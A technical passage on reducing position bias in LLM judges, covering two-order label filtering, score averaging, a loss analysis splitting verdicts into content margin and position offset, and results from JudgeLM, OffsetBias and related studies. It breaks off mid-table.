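A stricter approach is to have the teacher label every pair in both orders and keep only the pairs where it picks the same answer both times. Wang and colleagues did this for PandaLM, with GPT-3.5 as the teacher, and ended up with 300,000 examples. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes two-order labelling as widely adopted for producing preference data.

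With the 100-pair teacher, this filter keeps 72 pairs, of which 60 have the right label (83%). It takes 200 calls to get them. The same 200 calls could instead label 200 different pairs once each:

| Use of 200 labelling calls | Pairs kept | Right labels | Wrong labels | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 pairs, one order each | 200 | 148 | 52 | 74% |
| 100 pairs, both orders, agreements only | 72 | 60 | 12 | 83% |

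The filter is more worthwhile when pairs are scarce and calls are cheap. When there are plenty of unlabelled pairs, it's less clear that 72 cleaner examples are better than 200 noisier ones. Because the filter removes only noise, it keeps every pair that the teacher gets wrong in both orders, and their share of the data rises from 12% to 17%.

Catching those errors requires a second source of judgment. Li and colleagues discarded every pair on which GPT-4 disagreed with an existing human label, which removes errors of both sorts. Because human labels were available, GPT-4 mainly contributed written explanations to Auto-J. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an assistant model to counter the teacher's bias toward its own answers. It corrects the written feedback as well as the labels, since a student can pick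 up the bias from either.

Filtered labels don't guarantee a consistent student. The 7-billion-parameter PandaLM was trained on filtered labels, yet it was consistent on just under 75% of JudgeLM's validation pairs. Filtering improves the labels, but the student still has to train on each pair in both orders to learn that answer position doesn't matter. Filtering also makes the swapped copy easier to build. Each pair that passes the filter already has an explanation written for each order, so nobody has to edit any text.

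The share of pairs the filter discards depends on the teacher and the task. In *CodeHOI* (2026), four frontier judges, including Opus 5.5, compared 120 pairs of computer-generated hand-and-object scenes. Swapping the order changed the preference on 11.7–20.0% of them. The filter would discard 24–53% of the pairs of closely matched summaries from Zarei and colleagues.

### What happens to close pairs

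The filter mostly removes close pairs, because judges flip most often on those, as the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) also notes. The drawback is that the student is left with easy pairs and is trained least on the close ones, where the order matters most.

Labels for close pairs, however, may not be very useful. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated some of their judgments three days later. Overall, they preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. But even an unreliable label has some use when it appears in both orders, because the student still can't predict it from the slot.

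One option for a developer who wants to keep the close pairs is to label every disagreement a tie, as *From Generation to Judgment* describes. This is reasonable if the answers are about equally good. It's wrong for hard questions with one correct answer, such as those in JudgeBench, where a disagreement only means that the teacher failed to identify it. A student trained on such ties learns to predict a tie whenever a question is difficult.

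If the teacher gives scores, averaging them over the two orders keeps more information than filtering. Suppose answer A scores 8 and B scores 7 when A comes first, but A scores 6 and B scores 8 when B comes first. The first answer scores higher both times, so the filter would drop the pair. The averages are 7 for A and 7.5 for B, a slight preference for B. Averaging cancels the position offset completely if it is the same in both orders. In this example, the offset is 1.5 points in favor of the first slot.

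*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) used this kind of averaging to build training pairs for a model that gives advice. Judgments from two-order comparisons matched the majority human ranking 73% of the time, against 63–69% when judges scored each answer separately. This supports comparing answers over scoring them separately, but it doesn't show that averaging is better than dropping pairs on which the two orders disagree. The researchers also required a minimum margin, which still removes close pairs.

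*CriterAlign* (2026) filters at a finer level. Its judge compares two pieces of code on many criteria, and the method drops only the criterion verdicts that change with the order, so the pair keeps the rest. Before filtering, the judge favoured A on 44.4% of criteria and B on 31.5%. Afterwards, it favoured B by 0.9 points. The paper reports removing about 34% of verdicts, but its totals before and after (75,177 and 55,511) imply 26%. The method was designed for judging, but a developer could also use it on a teacher's labels.

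Park and colleagues, by contrast, threw out the easy pairs. They had strong models write answers that looked good but contained deliberate errors, and paired these with sound answers. They then discarded every pair that both GPT-3.5 and an earlier version of their own judge got right. This step and the removal of badly written answers eliminated about 60% of the pairs, leaving 8,504 difficult ones. They could keep the hard cases because the labels came from how they had built the pairs, not from a teacher model's judgment of which answer was better.

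## What both orders change in the training loss

When the training data includes swapped copies, each labelled pair adds two terms to the training loss, one for each order. Together they penalise the judge for favouring a position. The penalty is strongest on close pairs, weakens as the judge becomes confident, and applies only to pairs in the training set, so some order sensitivity is likely to remain after training.

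### Content margin and position offset

Write f(a, b) for the judge's log-odds that the first answer is better when *a* comes first and *b* second. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and positive log-odds favour the first slot. After a swap, f(b, a) is again the log-odds for the first slot, which now holds *b*. These two numbers give the pair's content margin and position offset:

- content margin: s = (f(a, b) − f(b, a)) / 2
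- position offset: o = (f(a, b) + f(b, a)) / 2

Then f(a, b) = o + s and f(b, a) = o − s. Suppose the judge gives the first slot a probability of 92% when *a* is there and 18% when *b* is there. These are log-odds of about 2.5 and −1.5, so s is about 2 and o is about 0.5. The judge clearly prefers *a* and leans slightly towards the first slot.

The split is only arithmetic, so it works for any judge and any pair. The margin and offset correspond to 2θ and 2β in *BayesJudge*, except that *BayesJudge* uses a single β per judge for all pairs. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also gives each judge one position term, alongside terms for quality, length and model family. Adjusting for position with this single term lowered the prediction error (log loss) on held-out judgments by 14–23% across the paper's four datasets.

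But offsets also vary from pair to pair. *The Format is the Filter* applies the same split to verdicts graded from −2 to 2. Its Nemotron judge favoured the first slot by an average of 0.89 when the answers differed and 0.92 when they were identical, where the margin has to be zero. The DeepSeek and Qwen judges favoured the second slot by 0.33 when the answers differed but called a tie on 95.8% and 99.6% of the identical pairs, so their offset depends on what is in the slots. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports significant position effects on 24 of 29 individual questions for GPT-4.1-mini, which had no significant lean overall. Offsets in different directions on different questions would produce that pattern.

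As with θ and β, the more probable verdict flips exactly when o is larger than s in absolute value, because s + o and s − o, the log-odds of naming *a* in the two orders, then have opposite signs. Here are three pairs with the same offset of 0.5:

| Content margin | Probability of naming *a*, *a* first | Probability of naming *a*, *a* second | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 82% | *a* both times |
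| 0.3 | 69% | 45% | first slot twice |
| −2 | 18% | 8% | *b* both times |

With this offset, the judge flips only on pairs whose margin lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so flips are concentrated among close pairs. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) treats a reversed verdict as a sign that the judge cannot resolve the comparison. The split between margin and offset supports a weaker conclusion, that the margin is smaller than the offset. A judge with a margin of 2 and an offset of 3 flips, but without the offset it would choose *a* with 88% probability.

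### The loss from the two copies

Let l(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)). This is −log sigmoid(z), the same loss that reward models use. If *a* is the labelled winner, the two copies contribute:

- original, with *a* first and the label "first": l(s + o)
- swapped copy, with *a* second and the label "second": l(s − o)

The second line holds because the log-odds for "second" are −f(b, a), which equals s − o. The average loss for the pair is

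L(s, o) = [l(s + o) + l(s − o)] / 2.

The curve l is convex, meaning that it bends upwards everywhere. The average of its values at two points equally far from s is therefore always higher than its value at s itself. For any given margin, the loss is lowest at o = 0, and an offset in either direction adds

L(s, o) − l(s) = ½ log(1 + 2 l''(s)(cosh o − 1)) ≈ ½ o² l''(s).

Here l''(s) measures how sharply the curve bends at s. It equals p(1 − p), where p = sigmoid(s) is the probability that the judge would give the labelled winner if it had no offset. The approximation works well for small offsets. For an offset of 0.5, the numbers are:

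| Content margin | p | Loss with no offset | Extra loss from the offset | Pull on the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.0309 | 0.122 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.0245 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.049 | 0.0057 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.0008 | 0.003 |

The pull on the offset o is the derivative of the loss with respect to o, which equals half the difference between the probabilities of a wrong verdict in the two orders. At a margin of 1, the judge is wrong 38% of the time when the winner comes second and 18% of the time when it comes first. At a margin of 5, those figures are 1.1% and 0.4%. The offset is the same size in both cases, but at the larger margin it hardly changes the loss, so training barely reduces the offset.

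The extra loss is the same for a margin of −s as for s. Mislabelling a pair therefore doesn't change how much the loss penalises the offset, although it does push the margin the wrong way.

For judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict, the formula covers only the final choice. The reasoning has usually settled which answer wins by then, so the margin is large and the penalty is tiny. Most of the bias would then be in the reasoning, where the loss does not split as neatly.

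### Why some offset can survive training

A judge can lower its loss by shrinking the offset or by raising the margin, and raising the margin usually lowers it more. For a pair with a margin of 1 and an offset of 0.5, the loss is 0.338. Removing the offset lowers the loss to 0.313, while raising the margin to 3 lowers it to 0.054. The larger margin also makes the judge's verdict on that pair much less likely to flip, so a judge can become consistent on its training pairs while keeping its offset of 0.5. It will then flip on a new pair whose margin is only 0.3.

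The labels affect how far the margin can grow. If similar pairs have conflicting labels, the judge can't become confident about them without memorising individual pairs. Until it does, their margins stay small, and the penalty on the offset continues to apply where flips are most likely. This is one argument for keeping close pairs in the data. It also suggests watching the number of epochs (passes through the training data), because the penalty stops once the judge has memorised the close pairs and become confident about them.

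The loss contains no terms for pairs outside the training set, so their offsets shrink only if the weights that training changed also affect them. A constant offset, where the judge adds the same number c to f(a, b) on every pair, should be the easiest kind to remove because every training pair helps reduce it. Training stops changing c once the average probability of a wrong verdict is the same in both orders.

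A judge can meet that condition and still flip many of its verdicts. It might favour the first slot on coding questions and the second slot equally strongly on essays. Its accuracy could then be the same in both orders, and no single c would help. To remove these biases, the judge has to learn a different correction for each kind of question and recognise those kinds in new data.

### Winner first, random order or both orders

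There are three basic ways to order the training pairs. The last column of the table gives the lowest loss a judge can reach if it ignores the answers' content.

| Design | Loss from one pair | Lowest loss without using content |
|---|---|---|
| Winner always first | l(s + o) | approaches 0 |
| Random single order | l(s + o) or l(s − o), with equal chances | about 0.693 |
| Both orders | [l(s + o) + l(s − o)] / 2 | 0.693 |

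If the winner always comes first, a judge that always answers "first" fits the data perfectly. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) begin with a loss that always puts the winner first, for a preference model at Google DeepMind. They describe the true preference probability as its best solution, but a model that always outputs 1 gets a lower loss under the formula as written. They warn that this loss might cause position bias, and they randomise the order to counter it. Their formula for the randomised version is the two-copy loss.

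Training on one randomly chosen order gives the same average loss as training on both, because the loss is l(s + o) half the time and l(s − o) the other half. But individual steps are noisier with a single order. At a margin of 1 and an offset of 0.5, a record with the winner first pushes the offset up by 0.18, which is the wrong direction, and a record with the winner second pushes it down by 0.38. Averaging over both copies pushes it down by a steady 0.098.

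Chance can also leave more winners in one slot than in the other. Among 10,000 pairs, the share of winners in the first slot is typically within about half a percentage point of 50%. A judge that learned a half-point imbalance would have an offset of only about 0.02. Among 100 pairs on one topic, a 55% share would not be unusual, and it corresponds to an offset of 0.2.

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, put the comparison on a general footing. They treat augmentation as averaging the loss over a group of transformations that leave the distribution of the data unchanged. For photographs, the group might contain all rotations, and the symmetry is only approximate. For answer pairs, it contains just two operations, swapping and leaving alone. As *RewardUQ* (2026) points out, a preference pair is equivalent to its flipped copy with the label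 inverted, so here the symmetry follows from what "better" means. (Labels from an annotator with position bias can still break it.)

When the symmetry is exact, Chen and colleagues prove that averaging leaves the expected gradient unchanged and reduces its variance. The reduction equals the average variance between the transformed copies of the same example. The simplest possible judge shows which part of the model benefits:

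f(a, b) = w · (φ(a) − φ(b)) + c,

where φ lists measurable features of an answer, w holds their weights, and c is a constant lean towards the first slot. When the symmetry holds, so that c should be zero, swapping a record reverses its gradient for c but leaves its gradient for w unchanged. Averaging the copies therefore removes noise from c alone. Training on both orders gives c = 0 exactly, while a random single order on 10,000 pairs typically leaves it about 0.02 away from zero. In large samples, the estimates of w are equally accurate either way. The second copy corrects the slot preference but adds nothing to what the judge knows about good answers.

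A language model's offset can vary with the content. The sharper theorems also don't cover fine-tuning a large network, because they assume either a strongly convex loss or a number of parameters that stays fixed as the data grows. The gap between the designs could therefore be wider than in the simple model, so it has to be measured. J1 measures it for a judge trained with reinforcement learning.

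*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested judges without training them, shuffling the order of the score options in a grading rubric and collecting ten judgments per item. In 10 of 12 cases, exactly balanced orders had no clear advantage over random ones in correlation with human scores. But ten random draws average out much better than the single draw that a training pair gets, so the result is only weak evidence about fixing one random order per pair.

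### Redrawing the order and counting the cost

A developer who trains on one random order per pair can draw the orders once or redraw them every epoch. With a fixed draw, the judge sees each pair in only one order and can fit it with any margin and offset that have the right total. Redrawing gives the same training objective as duplication. Chen and colleagues show that using a new random transformation at every step gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the loss averaged over the transformations.

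Judges often train for only a few epochs, though, and redrawing the order each epoch leaves half of the pairs seen in only one order after two epochs, and a quarter after three. An easy fix is to draw the order at random in the first epoch and use the opposite order in the second. The judge then sees the same records as in one epoch of duplicated data.

The two copies' opposing pushes on the offset cancel within a step only if both copies are in the same batch, the group of records the model processes before each update. Ordinary shuffling usually separates them. Keeping them together halves the number of different pairs per batch, which makes the gradient for content noisier.

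The cost of duplication depends on what the developer holds equal:

| Design | Labelled pairs | Epochs | Records processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random single order | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Both orders | 10,000 | 1 | 20,000 |
| Random order, then the opposite | 10,000 | 2 | 20,000 |
| Random single order, more labels | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 |

With the same labels, one epoch on both orders takes twice as much compute as one epoch on single orders, so comparing the first two rows would confuse the effect of the swap with that of extra training. The third row is a fairer control, but it uses the same records as duplication. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the second order by training for two epochs on a fixed random order.

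The same number of records could hold both orders of each pair or twice as many labelled pairs in one order each. *What Proves You Wrong* warns evaluators against counting the two orders of a pair as independent observations, since this would double the apparent sample. The same applies in training, where 20,000 records made from 10,000 pairs contain only 10,000 labels. In the simple model above, 20,000 different pairs would give better estimates of the content weights but leave a tiny lean. So duplication makes most sense when labels are scarce, as they often are when people provide them. If labels are plentiful, showing each pair once, in a random order, is probably a better use of the same compute.

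### What developers do in practice

Some developers randomise the answer order, while others include each pair in both orders. *Self-Taught Evaluators* places the winner at random and then samples equal numbers of "A is better" and "B is better" examples. This balancing is useful because the method trains only on the model's own correct judgments, picked from 15 attempts per pair. A model that leans towards A will get more pairs right when the winner is A, so selecting correct judgments could bring back the imbalance that random placement removed.

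The resulting judge was almost equally accurate in both orders on the validation set of HelpSteer2, a collection of answers with quality ratings:

| Judge | Accuracy in each order | Position-consistent accuracy | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 65.2% / 65.8% | 56.5% | 18% |
| After the fifth round | 71.6% / 70.3% | 60.6% | 21% |

The last column gives the flip rate, which is twice the gap between average accuracy and position-consistent accuracy if the judge always names a winner. Training made the judge more accurate, but apparently no more consistent. The starting model already favoured the two slots about equally, so there was little consistent position bias to remove. The remaining flips were also split about equally between the slots, and some may be sampling noise. No version was trained without randomised orders, so the effect of randomising can't be determined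 from these figures.

Researchers still randomise answer order. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) does so when collecting rewards, and the results of its judge, Rubric-ARM, changed little when the test order changed. Another judge, RRM-7B, scored 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in the other on an instruction-following test, so it must have changed its verdict on at least 46% of the pairs. But the two judges differ in many other ways, so random ordering may not explain the gap.

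Tang and colleagues found that randomising the order was not enough. They write that position bias "cannot be removed perfectly", and that a model in training easily exploits the remaining bias if the judge sees only one order. They therefore run their preference model on both orders and choose *a* if the model gives the first slot a higher probability when *a* is there than when *b* is. In terms of the split, this compares sigmoid(o + s) with sigmoid(o − s). The first is larger exactly when s is positive, so the offset o does not affect the verdict.

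Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, instead duplicated each pair, with one training row per order. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters to output "A" or "B", and it was right on 68.8% of individual rows in the evaluation data. They still ran the trained judge twice on every comparison and averaged the two probabilities.

Averaging the probabilities from both orders gives the right winner but understates the judge's confidence. Take a pair with a margin of 1 and an offset of 2. The judge picks *a* with probability 95% when *a* comes first and 27% when it comes second, for an average of 61%. With no offset, the probability would be 73%. *DIAL* (2026) shows that averaging the log-odds instead cancels the offset exactly. In *OSCAR*, Liu and colleagues derive the size of the loss from averaging probabilities for close pairs. If a judge picks the first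 of two equally good answers 90% of the time, its averaged probabilities respond to quality differences at only 36% of its true strength. The choice of average matters less when training leaves a smaller offset.

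## Supervised fine-tuning with and without swapped copies

JudgeLM and OffsetBias each compare judges trained with and without swapping. Swapping removed about a fifth of the inconsistent verdicts when training on JudgeLM's 3,500 pairs, but barely changed consistency with OffsetBias's 80,000. Larger models, more labels and harder pairs reduced order dependence by at least as much, and usually also made the judge more accurate.

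### Swapping 3,500 pairs

Zhu and colleagues ran their test on the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM, which starts from a chat model called Vicuna. They fine-tuned it on 3,500 pairs with GPT-4's labels, once with swapping and once without, and tested both judges on 5,000 validation pairs. Agreement in the table is the share of verdicts that match GPT-4's.

| | Without swapping | With swapping | Change |
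|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with GPT-4 | 75.87% | 76.51% | +0.64 |
| Consistency rate | 73.45% | 78.89% | +5.44 |
| Bias toward the first slot | 19.83% | 15.34% | −4.49 |
| Bias toward the second slot | 6.72% | 5.77% | −0.95 |
| Delta bias | 13.11 | 9.57 | −3.54 |

The share of inconsistent pairs fell by about a fifth, from 26.55% to 21.11%. Nearly three quarters of the delta bias remained, and the judge still favoured the first slot more than twice as often as the second.

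Adding swapped copies made this judge consistent on 272 more of the 5,000 pairs, far more than chance in the test sample could explain. Agreement rose by only about 32 verdicts, which could easily be chance, so there is little sign that the swapped copies made the judge better at telling good answers from bad ones.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison starting from LLaMA, the model Vicuna was made from. Swapping again raised both consistency, from 69.59% to 73.50%, and agreement, from 71.30% to 72.41%, but it removed only 13% of the inconsistency.

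The judge trained without swapped copies probably had a strong bias towards the first slot because the starting model had one and 3,500 pairs were too few to remove it. Swapping could instead have helped by correcting an imbalance in the data, if the better answer was in the first slot too often, but this seems less likely. Zhu and colleagues chose the answer pairs at random, which should have left the winners roughly balanced, though they don't report the count. GPT-4's own slight bias was towards the second slot, so its labels are unlikely to have caused a strong bias towards the first.

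The amount of training is less clear. The paper lists three epochs and batches of 128 records for JudgeLM, so 3,500 pairs would give about 82 weight updates. If a swapped copy of each pair were added, there would be about 164 updates, and some of the improvement could come from the longer training.

However, the training command that Zhu and colleagues released appears to swap half of the records instead of adding copies, which would keep the number of updates equal. If the original order was already random, swapping a random half once just produces another random order, and there is no reason to expect that to help. Swapping could help if the program picks a new random order in each epoch, because about three quarters of the pairs would then appear in both orders over three epochs. It could also help if the original order was less balanced than it seems. The paper doesn't say which version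 of swapping the experiment used.

### What new labels add that copies don't

Zhu and colleagues also trained the same 7-billion-parameter judge on larger datasets without swapping, which shows what a developer could get by buying more labels instead of adding swapped copies of existing examples.

| Training data | Agreement with GPT-4 | Consistency rate | Delta bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 pairs, swapped | 76.51% | 78.89% | 9.57 |
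| 10,000 pairs | 78.89% | 78.25% | 12.85 |
| 30,000 pairs | 81.43% | 80.89% | 9.97 |
| 100,000 pairs | 83.71% | 82.62% | 7.24 |

The judge trained on 10,000 unswapped pairs was about as consistent as the one trained on 3,500 swapped pairs. The additional labels also raised agreement by three points over the 3,500-pair baseline, while swapping hardly raised it. But the additional labels hardly changed the judge's bias towards the answer shown first.

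Interpolating between the rows on a logarithmic scale gives a rough exchange rate. To match the swapped judge without swapping, a developer would need about

- 4,400 pairs for the same agreement,
- 13,000 pairs for the same consistency rate,
- 36,000 pairs for the same delta bias.

This fits the earlier argument from the training loss that a second copy mainly corrects the slot preference.

Zhu and colleagues spent about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgments, or four cents each. At that rate, going from 3,500 to 10,000 pairs costs about $260, which is easy to justify. Human labels cost far more, so swapped copies are more attractive when people do the labelling.

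A developer can of course swap a large dataset too. Zhu and colleagues did this for their final judges, which they trained on 100,000 pairs with swapping and with reference answers in some of the records. They tested these judges without references, so the results can be set beside those of the plain judges:

| Model size | Agreement, plain | Agreement, full recipe | Consistency, plain | Consistency, full recipe |
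|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 83.71% | 81.11% | 82.62% | 83.57% |
| 13 billion | 85.87% | 84.33% | 83.01% | 85.01% |
| 33 billion | 90.06% | 89.03% | 87.93% | 91.36% |

The full recipe made all three judges more consistent, but all three agreed with GPT-4 less often. The reference answers may have lowered agreement, because they leave fewer training records in the format of this test. For the smallest judge, the full recipe added less than one point of consistency, while swapping alone on 3,500 pairs added 5.44. This suggests that swapping helps less as the number of labels grows, although only a run with 100,000 swapped pairs and no references could show it directly. The largest judge gained 3.43 points with the full recipe, so the benefit may not shrink for every model.

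### Other changes to the same judge

Swapping was one of several changes that Zhu and colleagues tried on the 3,500-pair judge. None of the other rows below involves swapping.

| Change | Agreement with GPT-4 | Consistency rate | Delta bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.87% | 73.45% | 13.11 |
| Swapping | 76.51% | 78.89% | 9.57 |
| Explanation before the scores | 75.54% | 74.39% | 4.50 |
| References in some training records | 76.86% | 77.13% | 11.73 |
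| References in training and testing | 80.15% | 81.23% | 4.33 |
| 13-billion-parameter model | 80.61% | 78.91% | 8.27 |
| 33-billion-parameter model | 85.38% | 85.16% | 3.84 |

Moving to the 13-billion-parameter model improved consistency by the same amount as swapping did, to within 0.02 points, and also raised agreement by almost five points. The 33-billion-parameter model trained on 3,500 unswapped pairs was more consistent than the smallest model trained on 100,000. Providing a reference answer also helped a lot, presumably because the judge can check each answer against it instead of comparing the two with each other, but the reference has to be available every time the judge runs.

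The row for explanations shows how a drop in delta bias can mislead. When the judge explained before scoring, its delta bias fell by two thirds, much further than with swapping, but it was still inconsistent on 25.6% of pairs, down from 26.6%. Its bias toward the first slot fell from 19.83% to 15.05%, while its bias toward the second rose from 6.72% to 10.56%. Zhu and colleagues write that explaining first "can alleviate the position bias". It did reduce the judge's net preference for the first slot, but order still changed the verdict almost as often as before, in a less predictable direction.

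All of these comparisons use the same baseline run. If that run was unusually inconsistent by chance, every change in the table would look better than it is. The unswapped judge trained on 10,000 pairs had nearly the same delta bias, so at least the baseline's lean toward one position was probably not due to chance.

### Swapping 80,000 pairs

Park and colleagues tested swapping on a much larger training set. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 80,000 pairs, mostly from human preference datasets, and about 197,000 individually scored answers. The judge always had to name a winner. They use "agreement" to mean the consistency rate between the two orders.

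The evaluation used three benchmarks. LLMBar contains many pairs in which the worse answer looks better at first sight, HHH-Alignment tests whether a judge recognises helpful, honest and harmless answers, and MT-Bench contains ordinary chat comparisons.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Accuracy, unswapped | Accuracy, swapped | Consistency, unswapped | Consistency, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 76.4% | 81.4% | 88.5% | 91.9% |
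| HHH-Alignment | 221 | 88.5% | 88.7% | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| MT-Bench | 2,354 | 78.7% | 80.5% | 88.3% | 88.4% |

With swapping, the judge was consistent on 14 more pairs in LLMBar, 7 fewer in HHH-Alignment and about 2 more in MT-Bench. Pooled consistency across the three rose from 88.7% to 89.0%. The gain on LLMBar and the loss on HHH-Alignment are both small enough to be due to chance, so they are not good evidence that swapping helps on deceptive pairs or hurts on questions of honesty and harm.

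Park and colleagues acknowledge that swapping did not significantly improve consistency, but point out that accuracy rose on every benchmark. They take this as evidence that swapping makes the judge more robust. On HHH-Alignment, the rise was one verdict out of 442. On LLMBar, accuracy rose five points, and fewer flips can't account for most of that. When the judge flips on a pair, one of its two verdicts is already right, so fixing the flip corrects only the other. The 3.4-point drop in flips can therefore add at most 1.7 points of accuracy. At least 3.3 points must come from pairs that the unswapped judge got wrong in both orders. On MT-Bench, where the flip rate barely changed, nearly all of the gain came from such pairs.

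Swapping also fixed errors unrelated to answer order, probably because it changed the mixture of training tasks. Park and colleagues added a swapped copy of each pair but couldn't do the same for single answers, so pairs went from about 29% of the training records to about 45%. The judge trained with swapping therefore had twice as much practice at comparing answers, and the test consisted entirely of comparisons. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra practice from that of the second order, because it had no run that repeated the unswapped pairs.

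The lack of change in consistency is less surprising. The paper doesn't state how the answers were ordered before swapping, but the winner can't always have come first. If it had, the unswapped judge would have learned to pick the first answer and scored about 50% on these benchmarks, which contain each pair in both orders. If the order was close to random, the winners in 80,000 pairs would be split almost evenly between the two positions, leaving a negligible imbalance for the swapped copies to correct. The unswapped judge also processed about 160,000 pairwise records over its two epochs, compared with about 10,500 for the unswapped JudgeLM, so it had far more opportunity to unlearn any position preference in the starting model.

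The judge's verdict still flips on 11% of the pairs when the answers are swapped. The only reported metrics are accuracy and consistency, so these flips could favor one slot or be split evenly between the two.

### Adding harder pairs

In OffsetBias, adding the new dataset of the same name improved consistency more than any other change. The training sets with and without it both included swapped copies.

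| Judge | LLMBar | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, untrained | 66.1% | 87.8% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Human and other existing preference data | 82.6% | 83.7% | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| The same, plus 8,504 hard pairs | 91.9% | 90.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |

Adding the hard pairs increased the pairwise data by only 12%, yet the overall flip rate fell from 20.5% to 11.0%. GPT-4o, a much larger model, reached 85.9% consistency on the same test. Accuracy also improved, for example from 73.7% to 77.9% when measured against MT-Bench's human labels.

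Park and colleagues built these pairs in two ways. For 3,062 of them, GPT-4 rewrote an instruction into a similar but different one and then answered the new version. The result is a polished answer to the wrong question, which they paired with a plainer answer to the right one. For the other 5,442, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate fault, such as a false fact or a missing part. Removing each ingredient in turn shows how much each contributed to consistency:

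| Training data | LLMBar | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 91.9% | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| No swapping | 88.5% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| No off-topic answers | 79.2% | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| No answers with deliberate faults | 88.1% | 93.7% | 80.7% |

On MT-Bench, removing the faulty answers raised the flip rate from 11.6% to 19.3%, while removing the swapped copies raised it by 0.1 percentage points. The off-topic answers mattered most on LLMBar, but Park and colleagues took their method for making these answers from that benchmark, so part of the effect comes from practice on the same kind of question.

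On HHH-Alignment, an apparent exception, consistency rose to 93.7% without the faulty answers, but accuracy fell from 88.7% to 83.3%. The share of pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders, calculated from the consistency and accuracy figures, rose from about 6% to nearly 14%, which accounts for the gain in consistency.

The hard pairs may have prevented flips by raising the content margin, which works even if the position offset stays the same. This is a guess, because Park and colleagues didn't measure margins. They also didn't add 8,504 ordinary pairs as a control, but JudgeLM needed nearly three times as many ordinary pairs to gain about five points of consistency. Adding 12% more pairs would be unlikely to give 9.5 points unless those pairs were unusually useful.

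### Millions of samples

In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used much more data to train two judges called FARE, with 8 and 20 billion parameters. They collected 2.5 million training samples. About a third were pairwise comparisons, and the rest were other judging tasks, such as finding the faulty step in a solution.

The training samples had labels but mostly no written explanations, so the judges produced their own through rejection sampling. For each sample, the current judge wrote four judgments. The researchers kept one that reached the right verdict, picked at random if there were several, and discarded the sample if there were none. They then fine-tuned the judge on the judgments they kept and moved on to the next batch.

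The table gives position-consistent accuracy before and after this training. ReasoningJudgeBench tests judgments of reasoning, and When2Call tests whether a model used a software tool when it should have.

| Judge | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench | When2Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, before | 48.3% | 40.6% | 59.7% |
| 8 billion, after | 55.7% | 51.1% | 80.3% |
| 20 billion, before | 59.4% | 50.5% | 61.3% |
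| 20 billion, after | 64.3% | 57.1% | 76.7% |

These gains are large, but position-consistent accuracy gives only an upper limit on the flip rate. For the smaller judge, that limit fell from 40.3% to 19.7% of pairs on When2Call, but on JudgeBench it is still 44.3% after training. The before-and-after comparison also measures the effect of the entire training mixture, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of samples, let alone the order of the answers.

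Xu and colleagues trained the larger judge on a further, well-chosen set of 15,000 pairs of coding answers, which raised its position-consistent accuracy at judging software tests by 10.5 points. The original 2.5 million samples had raised it by 11.7 points.

Keeping only correct judgments, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, can unbalance the slots again, even after swapping. Suppose a judge favors the first slot, and on some close pairs it is right 60% of the time when the winner comes first and 40% of the time when the winner comes second. With four attempts, it gets at least one right verdict on 97.4% of the winner-first records and 87.0% of the others. The winner then comes first in 52.8% of the surviving records, even if the original data was balanced. More attempts reduce the imbalance. A simpler fix is to keep a pair only if both copies get a correct verdict, but this discards more of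 the close pairs.

### Cleaner labels and repeated runs

In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu and colleagues tried to make judges more consistent by cleaning the labels. Their method, REPAIR, uses the labelled comparisons for each prompt to rank the answers, then generates new comparisons from the ranking. An answer's rank depends on its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of comparisons it was in.

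Suppose the labels for four summaries say that A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and A beats D. The first three contradict each other. A scores (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33, B and C each score 0, and D scores −1. This ranks A first, B and C tied for second, and D last. REPAIR reverses the label that put C above A, adds the missing labels that B and C each beat D, and drops the comparison between B and C because they are tied.

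Liu and colleagues tested this on human comparisons of summaries. They flipped 10% of the labels to simulate noise, then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on either the noisy labels or the repaired ones. Before fine-tuning, the model's consistency rate was 70.2%. Fine-tuning raised it to 88.4% with the noisy labels and 91.2% with the repaired ones.

Ordinary fine-tuning produced the more striking gain, removing about 60% of the inconsistency even though a tenth of the labels were deliberately wrong. The further 2.8 points from repair can't be credited to swapping, because REPAIR also corrects labels, adds comparisons between previously uncompared answers, drops ties, and expands the data from 14,800 to 30,900 comparisons. The paper lists perfect commutativity for the repaired data and no figure for the original labels, which suggests that only the repaired data contains pairs in both orders.

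A second experiment removed the difference in size by drawing a random sample of 14,800 comparisons from the repaired data. Its results sit oddly beside the first:

| Training data | Consistency, first experiment | Consistency, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
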